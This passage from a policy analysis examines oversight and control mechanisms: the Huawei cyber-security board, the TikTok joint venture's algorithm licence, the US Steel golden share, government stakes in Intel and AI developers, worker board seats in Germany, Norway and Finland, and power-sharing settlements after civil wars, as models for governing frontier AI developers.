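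In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. Two years later, in its *2017 Annual Report*, it could give "only limited assurance" of this, although the centre had again done everything required of it. The board said the concerns had come to light because the oversight was working properly.

In 2019 the board described further significant problems in Huawei's engineering but ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause, according to Li and Soo. Converge Digest reported that in 2020 the board disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its repair programme.

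Assurance was limited because the inspectors could only find defects, while Huawei itself had to change how it wrote software. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* says that by 2020 the centre had become more capable and that Ernst & Young had found no major concern about its independence from Huawei's headquarters, so poor inspection does not explain the limit. The board acknowledged in its *2020 Annual Report* that it had "no direct locus" in Huawei's wider corporate strategy. It could advise the British government that the risk remained, but the report gives no sign that the board could make Huawei remove it.

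The board's findings also weaken the case for inspecting only for sabotage, because an attacker can exploit a careless flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

### The joint venture of January 2026

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by the following January or face a ban. The law also prohibited ByteDance and the new owners from cooperating on the operation of a recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the sale-or-ban requirement, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while he looked for a deal. ByteDance and investors completed one on 22 January 2026.

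New investors received half of the joint venture, including 15% each for Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati-backed investment firm MGX. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and affiliates of its existing investors took 30.1%, according to Fortune (2025). ByteDance and these affiliates therefore still own half of the business, though the affiliates don't have to vote with ByteDance.

The venture has seven directors, most of them American. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, and executives from Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX among them. It describes only Raul Fernandez, who runs the technology company DXC, as independent. Fernandez chairs the security committee, and the only other member listed is a director from MGX. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and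 its security chief, Will Farrell, both previously worked at TikTok.

| Matter | Joint venture | Oracle | ByteDance's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Seven seats | One director | One director, TikTok's global chief executive |
| American users' data | Runs the security programme | Stores the data | Access not disclosed in full |
| Recommendation algorithm | Retrains, tests and updates it | Stores it | Licenses it to the venture |
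| Source code | Reviews it | Helps with the review | Supplied the original code |
| Content moderation | Decides policy | No announced role | No announced role |
| E-commerce, advertising and marketing | No announced role | No announced role | Manages them |

The board can appoint the chief executive and oversee decisions on content. Oracle has more direct control over the computers. It could presumably shut the system down or refuse to run an update, but the public does not know whether its contract allows either. Senator Markey's office says he has asked Oracle what the terms of its role in code review are and whether it has authority over any other safeguards.

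Oracle also has a conflict of interest. It helps to check a business in which it has a 15% stake and a director, so finding a serious problem could make that stake less valuable. Outside cybersecurity experts are supposed to audit and certify the venture's data programme, which provides another check, but the venture has not announced any role for government inspectors. Under Project Texas, the proposal the government rejected, ByteDance had offered to let officials examine its code. On the public terms, the government may now see less of the code than it would have under that proposal.

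### The licensed algorithm

The government changed who owned most of TikTok's American business and who ran it, but the business still depends on ByteDance for its most important software. *A spin-off deal saved TikTok's US future* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had suggested a licence could help win Beijing's approval. In September 2025 a spokesperson for the House Select Committee on China had said that, under the law, "there can't be any shared algorithm with ByteDance." Trump nevertheless declared that the deal met the law's requirements.

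Markey argues that the licence is the kind of continuing relationship that Congress meant to end. He opposed the 2024 law and wanted to keep TikTok online, so his objection does not come from wanting a ban. In his letter, he asks whether anyone could stop China from manipulating the new service, but he presents no evidence that China has done so.

ByteDance could send a harmful change inside an urgent security update. Reviewers may miss the change if the venture installs the update at once, but a thorough review would leave users exposed to the security flaw until it is finished. Markey concludes that code review does not protect adequately against this.

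The venture's other safeguard is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. This could replace some of what the system learned under ByteDance, but TikTok also uses software to decide which videos are eligible for recommendation and how to rank them. Markey asked which of these systems the venture would retrain, on what data and by when. He also asked whether the licence was a one-off copy of the code or let ByteDance keep monitoring it. If it was a one-off copy that Americans now maintain, he would have much less reason to worry about malicious updates.

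The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress* reported that members of both parties had asked for such details as soon as the deal closed. They have had trouble getting answers in public. Farrell was due to discuss the safeguards with the House committee on 15 September 2026, but TikTok withdrew on 27 August, citing litigation over child safety. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said he did not know whether the American venture or ByteDance had decided to withdraw (Levine, 2026, *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*).

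Any company facing lawsuits might avoid a public meeting, so the withdrawal does not prove that ByteDance controls the venture. But seven months after the sale, the chairman of a committee monitoring it could not tell who was in charge. The Information later reported that Farrell would appear on 15 December, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Reuters, *TikTok participera à une réunion de la Chambre des représentants américaine*).

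### US Steel's golden share

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025 for nearly $15 billion, the US government made a "golden share" a condition of approval rather than insisting on American owners. A golden share gives its holder power over certain decisions, whatever the other shareholders want. Holland & Knight (2025) note that such shares are rare in the United States, though Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems and France has one in Thales.

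The US Steel share lets the government appoint and remove one independent director. Without the government's consent, the company cannot:

- cut the capital investment it has committed to;
- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or change its name;
- reincorporate abroad;
- move production or jobs out of the United States;
- close factories covered by the agreement.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced most of these terms on social media, according to Fortune (2025). The terms let the government block changes, but they do not let it run the company by, for example, choosing US Steel's products or setting its prices. The government also does not have to cover the losses of a factory it keeps open.

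In September 2025, about three months after Nippon bought US Steel, Trump used the veto to halt a planned shutdown of a plant in Granite City, Illinois, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Paoli (2025). The company had a business reason to close the plant, but the government stopped it without buying any stock or waiting for a court.

It apparently did so before it had used its right to appoint a director. In a letter of 20 November, Trump named William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the veto on his behalf, and appointed a director at the same time. Trump chose two Commerce Department officials to monitor the company, according to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U. S. Steel Golden Share* (2025). If the second official is the new director, "independent" must mean independent of Nippon, not of the government.

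A director could still give the government earlier notice of a planned closure, but has only one vote. The share lets the government block a listed action even if every director supports it.

The share is also better protected than the Ben & Jerry's board was. Its terms are in both US Steel's charter and a national security agreement with the government, and the government can sue in its own name. The government got those terms while Nippon still needed its approval. With TikTok, the government gave up much of its leverage when Trump declared the sale sufficient, and it has not announced a comparable veto over the algorithm.

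A veto like the one at US Steel would be harder to use on an AI developer. Closing a steelworks takes time and workers notice, whereas an AI company can release a model in minutes or run it internally without announcing it. A golden share that covered releases would therefore need a notice period, and the government would need evaluators to help it understand what it was approving.

### Intel without a seat

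In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy $8.9 billion of stock in Intel, the American chip maker. This gave it nearly 10% of the company and made it the largest shareholder, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. The stake was passive and came without board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The government also got an option to buy another 5% if Intel lost majority control of its chip-manufacturing business. The option could discourage Intel from selling that business, but it doesn't give the government a veto over a sale.

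Intel's shares then rose sharply. Trump has boasted that the stake is worth more than $60 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. He had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, but stopped after the government took its stake. This suggests that Intel gained at least as much influence over Trump as he gained over Intel, although he could have stopped for other reasons.

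### Proposals for AI developers

Politicians and OpenAI proposed similar stakes in frontier developers in 2026. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. Sanders estimated that the resulting fund would hold nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

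A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund. It would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the summary quoted in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported that an earlier description also gave the government equal representation on each board.

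Owning half of the stock would not automatically give a fund half of the control. At OpenAI, the Foundation chooses the directors through its special shares, so a fund with half of the ordinary shares would elect none of them. Under Anthropic's voting structure since its listing, half of the Class A shares would carry about 25% of the votes on general shareholder matters, because the founders' single share carries 50.1%. Congress would have to override these charters to give the commission the power that Sanders describes. Even then, the commission could affect model releases only through directors willing to act for it.

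The bill has "virtually no chance" of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The article also mentions critics who point out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval, limits itself to 10% of any listed company.

OpenAI proposed giving the government much less control. In July 2026 it was in early talks about giving the government 5% of its stock, then worth nearly $43 billion. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI to contribute the same proportion to a public fund, modelled on the one that pays Alaskans a yearly share of the state's oil wealth. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, noted that the plan did not include board positions. It would probably have needed an act of Congress.

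A 5% stake without a seat would have given the government little power it didn't already have. In June it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and at the administration's request OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that observers saw the offer as an attempt to get closer to the administration.

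The stake could make the government less willing to regulate OpenAI. If it halted a model and the company's value fell by 10%, a 5% stake at the July valuation would lose about $4.3 billion. The Treasury could absorb that, but voters who expected a dividend might resent it. Supporters of public ownership argue that the public already bears many of AI's risks and ought to share the profits. That is a good argument for a dividend, but it does not show that owning shares would help the government restrain a developer.

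### Political use of a veto

The golden share worked in Granite City because one official could refuse consent without persuading anybody else, but this also makes the share open to abuse. US Steel's charter requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" for the listed decisions while Trump is president, according to Spotlight PA (2025). Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold the power. The White House, however, said that the share belonged to whoever was president.

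The clause that Spotlight PA quotes sets no criteria for when the president may refuse. A president could therefore block a closure to protect national security, to help a candidate in Illinois or to get something unrelated from the company, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. The decision to keep Granite City open may have been right for the town and still have had little to do with national security.

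Some arguments favour trusting an elected official with such a veto. Voters can remove a president, whereas nobody outside Anthropic elects its trustees, and a government that owns no stock has less reason than an investor to favour profit over safety. The list of US Steel decisions subject to the veto is also public and fairly short. But elections come too late to undo a release, and voters cannot judge a refusal if the reasons are classified.

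A president can also influence a board without any formal right. On 12 November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, after reports about his personal relationships. One was with a Chinese executive who, US officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him. Huang denies that Trump pressured the directors and says the relationship did not compromise national security. Trump said the directors were easy to convince once Nvidia's share price began to fall.

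Huang also testified that the White House had asked for a donation to its new ballroom, to which Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million. He called it an honour to contribute. There is no evidence that Nvidia got anything in return, but it had an obvious reason to donate because it needs the administration's permission to export chips.

A frontier developer that needed the president's personal consent for its releases would have the same reason, and its rivals would benefit if the president refused. A federal judge has already found that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Congress could reduce the danger by giving the veto to an agency instead of a named person, requiring written reasons tied to specific risks, and allowing a quick appeal to a court. Appeals would slow some urgent decisions, so the agency would also need the power to halt a release briefly while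 the court considered the case.

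## Workers' seats on company boards

Governments can also require companies to give board seats to workers. Germany has required this of many companies since the early 1950s, and Norway and Finland later passed their own laws. Each law set a cutoff, by date or number of employees, that determined which companies' workers could have seats. Economists can compare companies on either side of the cutoff, which nobody can do for Anthropic's trust or US Steel's golden share. These comparisons provide the best causal evidence on what a guaranteed minority of seats achieves, although they mostly concern pay, jobs and investment.

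### The German forms

German stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The supervisory board often has to approve large investments as well. In many companies, employees elect part of the supervisory board. At their workplace, they can also elect a works council, which has no board seat but has to consent to certain decisions.

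| Form | Where it applies | Workers' share of the board | What workers can block on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (1952) | Companies with 501 to 2,000 employees; most smaller stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 | One third | Nothing |
| Near-parity (1976) | Companies with more than 2,000 employees | Half, but the chair, usually a shareholder representative, breaks ties | Nothing, if the shareholders' side votes together |
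| Full parity (1951) | Coal, steel and mining companies with more than 1,000 employees | Half, with a neutral member instead of a shareholders' casting vote | The choice of labour director |
| Works council | Individual workplaces, if employees elect one | None | Specific decisions, such as changes to working hours |

The labour director is an executive in charge of staff matters. In coal and steel companies, the supervisory board cannot appoint or dismiss this person if most worker representatives vote against it.

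Worker directors have the same rights as the shareholders' directors, including the right to information, and most also sit on a works council. They therefore depend less on management for information than OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees do. But Germany's largest unions opposed the one-third rule when parliament introduced it, because they thought it favoured the owners.

### Companies founded on either side of August 1994

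Companies with worker directors tend to be larger and older than those without, and large companies pay more anyway. In a simple comparison of wages, the effects of size would therefore look like effects of the seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) avoided this problem by using a political compromise.

Until 1994, even small German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. The government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. In late May 1994 they agreed to abolish it only for companies founded on or after 10 August. Older companies had to keep their worker directors and could not avoid the rule by registering again. The deal came too late for most founders to plan around it, so a company founded in 1993 should resemble one founded in 1995 apart from this rule.

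Jäger and colleagues compared 229 stock corporations founded within two years of the cutoff. They also compared older and younger limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to check whether a company's age affected its wages.

Worker directors had no detectable effect on pay. Companies with them paid similar workers an estimated 0.4% to 2.3% more, but none of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the simplest comparisons, the researchers could rule out an effect above 4%. Workers did not receive a larger share of the company's income either.

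Companies with worker directors had roughly 55% to 80% more fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, per employee. Opponents had predicted that investors would put less money into these companies because workers could claim more of the returns. The margin of error runs from almost no difference to well over double, so the figures are better evidence that worker directors did not deter investment than that they greatly increased it.

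### Norway's threshold of 30 employees

In Norway, employees can demand one board seat once a company has 30 employees, and up to a third of the seats once it has more than 50. Norwegian companies have a single board, so worker directors are closer to daily management than in Germany. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) studied these seats using records of workers, companies and boards from 2004 to 2014.

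At first sight, workers' seats on company boards seem to make pay higher and steadier. Employees of companies with worker directors earned about 16% more per hour than other employees. People who moved to such a company gained about 4% compared with colleagues who left the same employer for a company without worker directors. When a company's value added (its revenue minus the cost of its inputs) fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.2% at companies with worker directors and by 0.9% at those without.

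But the companies with worker directors were also larger and more unionised. To isolate the effect of the seats, Blandhol and colleagues compared companies just above and just below the 30-employee line. Those just above it were far more likely to have worker directors, but did not pay more. The researchers also followed 789 companies that introduced worker directors between 2006 and 2012, and found no significant change in pay relative to companies that did so later. Once the researchers accounted for size and union membership, the apparent benefits disappeared.

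The comparison at 30 employees tests one seat at a small company. A third of a large company's board might achieve more.

### Finland's seats without votes

Finland introduced a weaker right in 1991. At companies with at least 150 employees, workers and management could agree on almost any form of representation. If they failed to agree, workers could claim a fifth of the seats on a board or management group, whichever the company chose. In a 1992 survey, about 70% of companies with worker representatives had put them on the management team, where fewer than 2% could vote.

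*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compares companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with companies that had 50 to 149. It uses their size before the law so that later growth or layoffs could not move a company between groups. The two groups had followed similar paths before the law, so the paper attributes the gap that opened afterwards to the new right.

Output per worker rose by about 7% relative to the smaller companies. The share of employees who lost their jobs and did not move straight to another fell by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13%. When Harju and colleagues adjusted for the many companies that crossed the 150-employee line after 1988, the estimated reduction was nearly 6 points. They found no clear effect on how many people left for another job. These changes happened during a deep recession, when Finnish unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%, so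 the effect on layoffs might be smaller in ordinary years.

In a 2020 survey of 111 worker representatives, fewer than 5% believed they could influence strategic decisions on production, outsourcing or investment. One said, "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". Only about a fifth of those invited answered the survey, but the answers are consistent with the right most representatives had, which was to receive information and to speak.

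### Protection in a downturn

The strongest German evidence that workers' seats matter comes from near-parity boards, where workers hold half the seats. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2018) studied the 100 largest listed German companies between 1990 and 2008, comparing those required to have such boards with the rest. When other companies in the same industry cut more than 5% of their workforce, companies with near-parity boards made no significant layoffs, according to Kim and colleagues' summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

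Employees of the near-parity companies earned 3.3% less, which the researchers interpret as a premium for job insurance. However, only skilled employees were protected. Unskilled manual workers were as exposed to job loss as they would have been elsewhere. Shareholders were neither better nor worse off.

This comparison is less reliable than the one around August 1994 because a company's number of employees, unlike its founding date, can change, partly through layoffs. The Norwegian findings are another reason for caution, since the steadier pay there turned out to reflect company size and unionisation. Still, the Finnish researchers used a better study design and found fewer job losses, so representation probably does protect workers in bad times. Jäger and colleagues found almost no change in how often employees left, but they studied smaller companies, where workers had a third of the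 seats, and averaged over good years and bad.

Earlier studies of near-parity boards mostly found that they had little effect on pay. Blandhol and colleagues report that Gorton and Schmid found in 2004 that raising workers' share of board seats from a third to a half had no significant effect on average wages. Jäger and colleagues cite a 1993 study by FitzRoy and Kraft that found small effects on labour costs after the 1976 law.

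### Testing the explanations

The most obvious explanation for these small effects is that owners still have the majority. Jäger and colleagues draw on Aghion and Tirole's work to argue that a minority has real authority only over matters the majority does not care much about, and owners do care about wages. If this is right, full parity should have larger effects, and it may have. Svejnar estimated in 1981 that introducing full parity raised pay in coal, steel and mining by 6%. But he compared whole industries using published wage tables, so something else about those industries after the war could explain the difference.

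The Finnish results suggest that information can be useful without a veto, because layoffs fell even though most representatives had no vote. Managers who tell employees early about a fall in orders may be able to agree with them on shorter hours or lower costs instead of redundancies. But this influence depends on management wanting to find an alternative, because representatives have no way to insist on one.

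Jäger and colleagues compared industries to test whether German workers already had so much influence through unions and works councils that a few directors could add little. Where collective agreements covered only about 43% of employees, worker directors still did not raise pay. Where works councils were common, the estimated effect on pay was slightly larger, the opposite of what we would expect if the councils had made the directors redundant. The tests are imperfect because even in the industries with fewer works councils, more than half of workplaces had one.

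The researchers may also have measured the wrong outcomes. Supervisory boards do not set wages directly. Their votes are often unanimous, so directors probably settle many disagreements beforehand. Avoiding layoffs was among representatives' most common goals in the Finnish survey, and the evidence on layoffs suggests that they achieve more on the things they care about most.

The owners' majority best explains why pay hardly changed. The seats still had some value, because workers apparently used them to get information and some job security.

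### Do works councils achieve more?

A works council decides fewer subjects than a supervisory board, but has a stronger right over them. If an employer needs the council's consent to change working hours, the council can refuse even if every director supports the change. This veto makes it more like the golden share in US Steel than a minority of board seats.

Even so, there is no good evidence that works councils affect pay or investment more than board seats do. Jäger and colleagues could not measure the councils' own effect because the 1994 reform did not change the rules for them. Employees also choose whether to elect a council, so workplaces with one probably differ in other ways from those without. Harju and colleagues describe the evidence, including research on works councils, as mixed on whether stronger participation rights raise wages.

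In 2008, Finland extended a form of workplace representation to companies with 20 to 29 employees, with limited effects. But these representatives can only delay decisions, so the reform does not show what effect a right to block them would have.

There is some evidence that works councils matter in other ways. When a 2013 European survey asked worker representatives to rate their influence on the most important recent decision at their workplace, Germany ranked near the top and Finland near the bottom. These are self-ratings, and the countries differ in many other respects, but the ranking is consistent with consent rights helping. A council can use real authority, for example by blocking an unpopular shift pattern, without changing average pay.

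### From wages to safety decisions

The Finnish data on sick leave are the closest any of these studies comes to measuring safety. About 8% of the employees studied took more than ten working days of sick leave in a year, and representation did not change that share. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even a small improvement. However, nearly every large Finnish workplace already had an elected health and safety representative, and sick leave measures harm to employees, not to the public.

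The findings on wages probably carry over to costly safety decisions, because delaying a profitable AI model takes money from the owners, as a pay rise does. If worker directors could not win pay rises against a shareholder majority, a minority of safety directors would probably struggle to win a long delay. They might have more success with requests that cost the owners less, such as an extra test or a fuller report.

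The finding on investment is less useful for predicting the effect of a safety director. Worker representatives often want their employer to invest more, because new equipment helps secure their jobs. A safety director might want a developer to train a smaller model or postpone a data centre, so investors would have more reason to fear a safety director than a worker representative.

Statistics on ordinary companies cannot show whether worker directors prevent rare disasters. Jäger and colleagues had wage data for 3,179 company-years, counting each company once for every year they observed it. If worker directors prevented one disaster in every thousand company-years, they would have prevented at most three in this sample. An effect of that size would still matter a great deal at a frontier developer.

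It also matters who elects the directors. Near-parity boards seem to have protected skilled employees but not unskilled ones, even though both groups could vote. People outside the company have no vote. Directors elected by OpenAI's employees would probably have voted to bring Altman back in November 2023.

Employees know what is happening inside a company. A director elected by OpenAI's engineers might have heard about the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face attack early enough to ask for the tests to stop.

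## Power sharing after civil wars

Worker directors in Germany can go to court if a company denies them their seats. After a civil war, there may be no court that both sides trust, and the side offering seats in a new government has often just been fighting the side meant to take them. Mediators still usually try to end such wars through power sharing, rules that guarantee rival groups a share of government, the armed forces, territory or the economy. The United Nations keeps a power-sharing expert on its standby team of mediators, according to an analysis from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA 2017). Countries have signed enough of these settlements for researchers to compare which guarantees lasted.

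### Why rebels distrust a promise of cabinet posts

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars and found that enemies could often agree. Seventeen led to formal peace talks, and nearly all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire, but many then collapsed.

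Walter argued that disarmament makes civil wars hard to settle. Two states that make peace can each keep an army behind their own border, so if one cheats, the other can still defend itself about as well as before. But the sides in a civil war have to form one state with one army. A rebel leader who becomes a minister and disbands his troops has no force to protect him if the president dismisses or arrests him.

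Disarmament after a civil war is a severe case of the commitment problem. Each rebel unit that disarms reduces what the government would lose by breaking its promise, so the promise becomes less believable as the rebels comply. Disarming in stages only postpones the danger, because the government can wait until the rebels are too weak to defend themselves. Even a plan that is 95% safe may be unacceptable to people who expect to die if it fails. New courts and ministries offer little reassurance at first, since former fighters from both sides staff them.

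In Walter's cases, talks always succeeded when an outside power guaranteed the terms, and usually failed when none did. A guarantor needed three things to be believed: its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish whichever side cheated, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in the country. But foreign governments may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to work, so the guarantees may not explain all of this success.

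Walter treated disarmament as equally dangerous for both sides. Johnson (2020), in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, points out that the government never fully disarms and usually has the advantage in the next election because it controls public money and officials. Rebels who expect to lose that election have a reason to return to war while they still have weapons. In Angola in 1992, the peace process was on schedule until the first-round presidential results heavily favoured the incumbent, and the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi went back to fighting.

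*Civil War Termination* (James Fearon and David Laitin, 2013) presents a model in which both sides know that sharing power amounts to a lottery between taking full control of the government and being eliminated.

### Four kinds of power sharing

Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of power sharing, and one agreement can combine several of them.

| Kind | What an agreement may guarantee | What the weaker side can then do without the government's help |
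|---|---|---|
| Political | Cabinet posts, seats in parliament, a veto over some laws | Block a law, if it has a veto |
| Military | Posts in the high command or defence ministry, places in the army for former rebels | Resist by force, if its old units still obey it |
| Territorial | Self-government for a region | Run the region's administration |
| Economic | A share of income from oil or minerals, seats on economic bodies | Spend the money once it has arrived |

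*Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2003) studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. It used survival analysis to estimate which features of a settlement make it last longer, and found that peace was more likely to endure the more kinds of power sharing an agreement contained. Hartzell and Hoddie thought that the combination made former enemies feel more secure. For example, if a president dismisses a group's ministers, the group may still govern its region and have officers in the army.

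All but one of the 38 settlements contained some form of power sharing, as Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) point out in *Safeguarding Democracy*. The study therefore compares more power sharing with less, and provides very little evidence about settlements with none. Enemies who could agree on four kinds may also have been readier for peace than those who could agree on only one.

Fontana (2020) repeated a later version of Hartzell and Hoddie's analysis with new data and found that commissions set up under peace agreements, which earlier researchers had overlooked, mattered in the long term.

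### What the parties carried out

An agreement to merge two armies protects nobody until the armies merge. Hoddie and Hartzell's *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003) examines the 16 agreements between 1980 and 1996 that shared or divided military power. It finds that peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties had fully carried out these terms.

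*From Words to Deeds* (Jarstad and Nilsson, 2008) extended this approach to political and territorial terms. *The IMPACT (Implementation of Pacts) Dataset Codebook* (Jarstad, Nilsson and Sundberg, 2012) describes the data, which cover full and partial peace agreements from 1989 to 2004 and record what the parties did afterwards. Peace was more likely to last when the parties had carried out military and territorial terms. Carrying out political terms, such as appointing rebels to the cabinet, did not make peace more likely to last. Martin similarly concluded, in work reviewed in *Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017), that regional self-government and proportional armed forces kept the peace longer than pacts between leaders.

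Jarstad and Nilsson explain their result with the idea of a costly signal, an action that reveals someone's intentions because an insincere person would not take it. As an invented example, suppose that a government which wants peace values it at 100, while a government which only wants the rebels to disarm expects to gain 30 by tricking them. Either government would lose only 5 by making a rebel leader a minister, because the president can dismiss him later. Both would do it, so the rebels learn nothing from the appointment. Either would lose 50 by handing over a province, because it would have to fight to get the province back, so only the government that wants peace would do this. A concession therefore has to be hard to undo before it can reveal a government's intentions.

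This argument has two problems. First, rebels who give up their troops also send a costly signal, but they make it easier for the government to betray them. Second, a province is useful to the rebels regardless of what it reveals about the government, because they can raise money and organise there. Johnson thinks that what an agreement leaves the rebels with matters more than what it signals. Amnesties and invitations to peacekeepers can also be costly signals, but in her data neither consistently made a war more likely to end.

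Jarstad and Nilsson's result may also partly reflect reverse causation. A government that expects fighting to resume will not hand over a province, so carrying out the terms could indicate that peace was already secure.

The evidence on merging armies is less encouraging than the signalling argument suggests. Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008), in *Rebel—Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, asked whether taking rebels into the national army could make up for the bargaining power they lose by disarming. They found it had generally not been effective, mostly because the agreements were badly designed or only partly carried out. Sustainable Security's *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* likewise found little evidence that merging armies made peace last in cases spanning four decades.

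### Coalitions that expire

Johnson's study offers an explanation for the poor record of political power sharing. Earlier researchers had put coalitions that end with the next election in the same category as constitutional rules that guarantee a group representation whoever wins. They had also counted giving rebel soldiers jobs in the army as military power sharing, even if the rebels' leaders got no say over how the army was used.

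Johnson collected 124 settlements signed in 48 countries between 1975 and 2015, which gave her 168 pairs of a government and a rebel group. She counted a conflict as over if fighting between the pair stopped within six months and did not resume for at least five years. That happened in 72 pairs, or 43%. She then estimated how the chance of ending an otherwise average conflict would vary with the terms of the settlement.

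| Terms of the settlement | Estimated chance that the conflict ends |
|---|---|
| No power sharing | 58% |
| Temporary coalition | 22% |
| Lasting constitutional guarantees | 94% |
| Rebel soldiers join the army, but their leaders get no command posts | 29% |
| Rebel soldiers join the army and their leaders get command posts | 82% |

The last two estimates come from a separate calculation, so they are best compared with each other. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because only about 22 of the settlements contained lasting constitutional guarantees and about 23 gave rebels command posts. But the differences are large, and they remained when Johnson controlled for how deadly the war had been, how strong the army was and how many groups had signed.

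In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the 2003 settlement gave the leaders of rival armed groups a share in an executive with one president and four vice-presidents. The arrangement ended with the 2006 elections, in which the Congolese Rally for Democracy, a former rebel group, won less than 5% of the vote. It had expected to do badly, and supported a new rebellion to keep its influence in the east. In Burundi, by contrast, the settlement gave the Tutsi minority extra seats in parliament and required a two-thirds majority for major laws, so Tutsi politicians could block such laws even after losing an election.

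Johnson also tested the belief that regional autonomy works better than sharing power in the capital. Once she excluded temporary coalitions, both helped. The estimated chance that the conflict would end was 53% with lasting guarantees in central government or the military command, 67% with regional autonomy, and 92% with both. This supports Hartzell and Hoddie's original argument for combining several kinds of power sharing, and contradicts the view that political posts are useless. Temporary posts seem to be worse than none, perhaps because they encourage rebels to prepare for losing them.

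### Inclusive, dispersive and constraining rules

In *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, Strøm, Gates and colleagues built a worldwide dataset of 19 power-sharing institutions, covering 1975 to 2010, and sorted them into three types. Inclusive rules give several groups a part in the same decisions, through broad coalitions, reserved posts or minority vetoes. Dispersive rules divide authority among separate bodies, usually regions. Constraining rules limit what anyone in power may do, through independent courts, civilian control of the armed forces and protection of religious freedom.

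Gates, Graham and colleagues used these data in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (2016) to study when civil wars begin and when they recur. Graham and colleagues also used them to study when democracies break down.

| Type | Effect on civil war | Effect on democracy after a recent conflict | Effect on democracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | No clear reduction | Helps it survive | No systematic effect |
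| Dispersive | No clear reduction | Makes it less stable | No systematic effect |
| Constraining | Reduces the risk | Helps it survive | Helps it survive |

Gates and colleagues attribute the success of constraining rules to who benefits from them. A cabinet post protects a politician, but an independent court can also protect ordinary members of a minority, who then have less reason to join a rebellion. Constraining rules also lower the stakes of an election, because a group that trusts the courts to protect its property and religion has less to fear from losing.

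Graham and colleagues cite research by Maeda, which found that military coups caused half of all democratic breakdowns between 1950 and 2004, and that elected leaders who seized extra power caused another 38%. So in almost nine out of ten cases, the people who ended democracy already commanded the army or the government. Rules that constrain both address this danger more directly than an extra cabinet seat does.

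The studies measure different things, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the evidence in favour of territorial power sharing. Jarstad and Nilsson, like Johnson, asked whether former enemies stopped fighting each other. Graham and colleagues asked whether democracy survived. Self-government for a region could end a war and still help break up the country later. Of 11 federations in modern history whose regions were defined by ethnicity, only four were still united in 2005. The dataset Graham and colleagues used also covers countries that have never had a civil war, and it mostly records what constitutions require, whether or not anyone obeys them.

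Bormann and colleagues (2019) tested how much it matters whether power-sharing rules are followed. They compared the rules' direct effect on ethnic conflict with their effect through actual power sharing, and found that the rules worked mostly through actual sharing. The difference between rules and practice is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. *Which institutions matter?* qualifies the case for constraints, finding that they clearly reduced the risk of civil war only in countries that also had free elections, while freer elections did not reduce it in countries without a capable parliament or independent courts.

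### South Sudan's first vice-president

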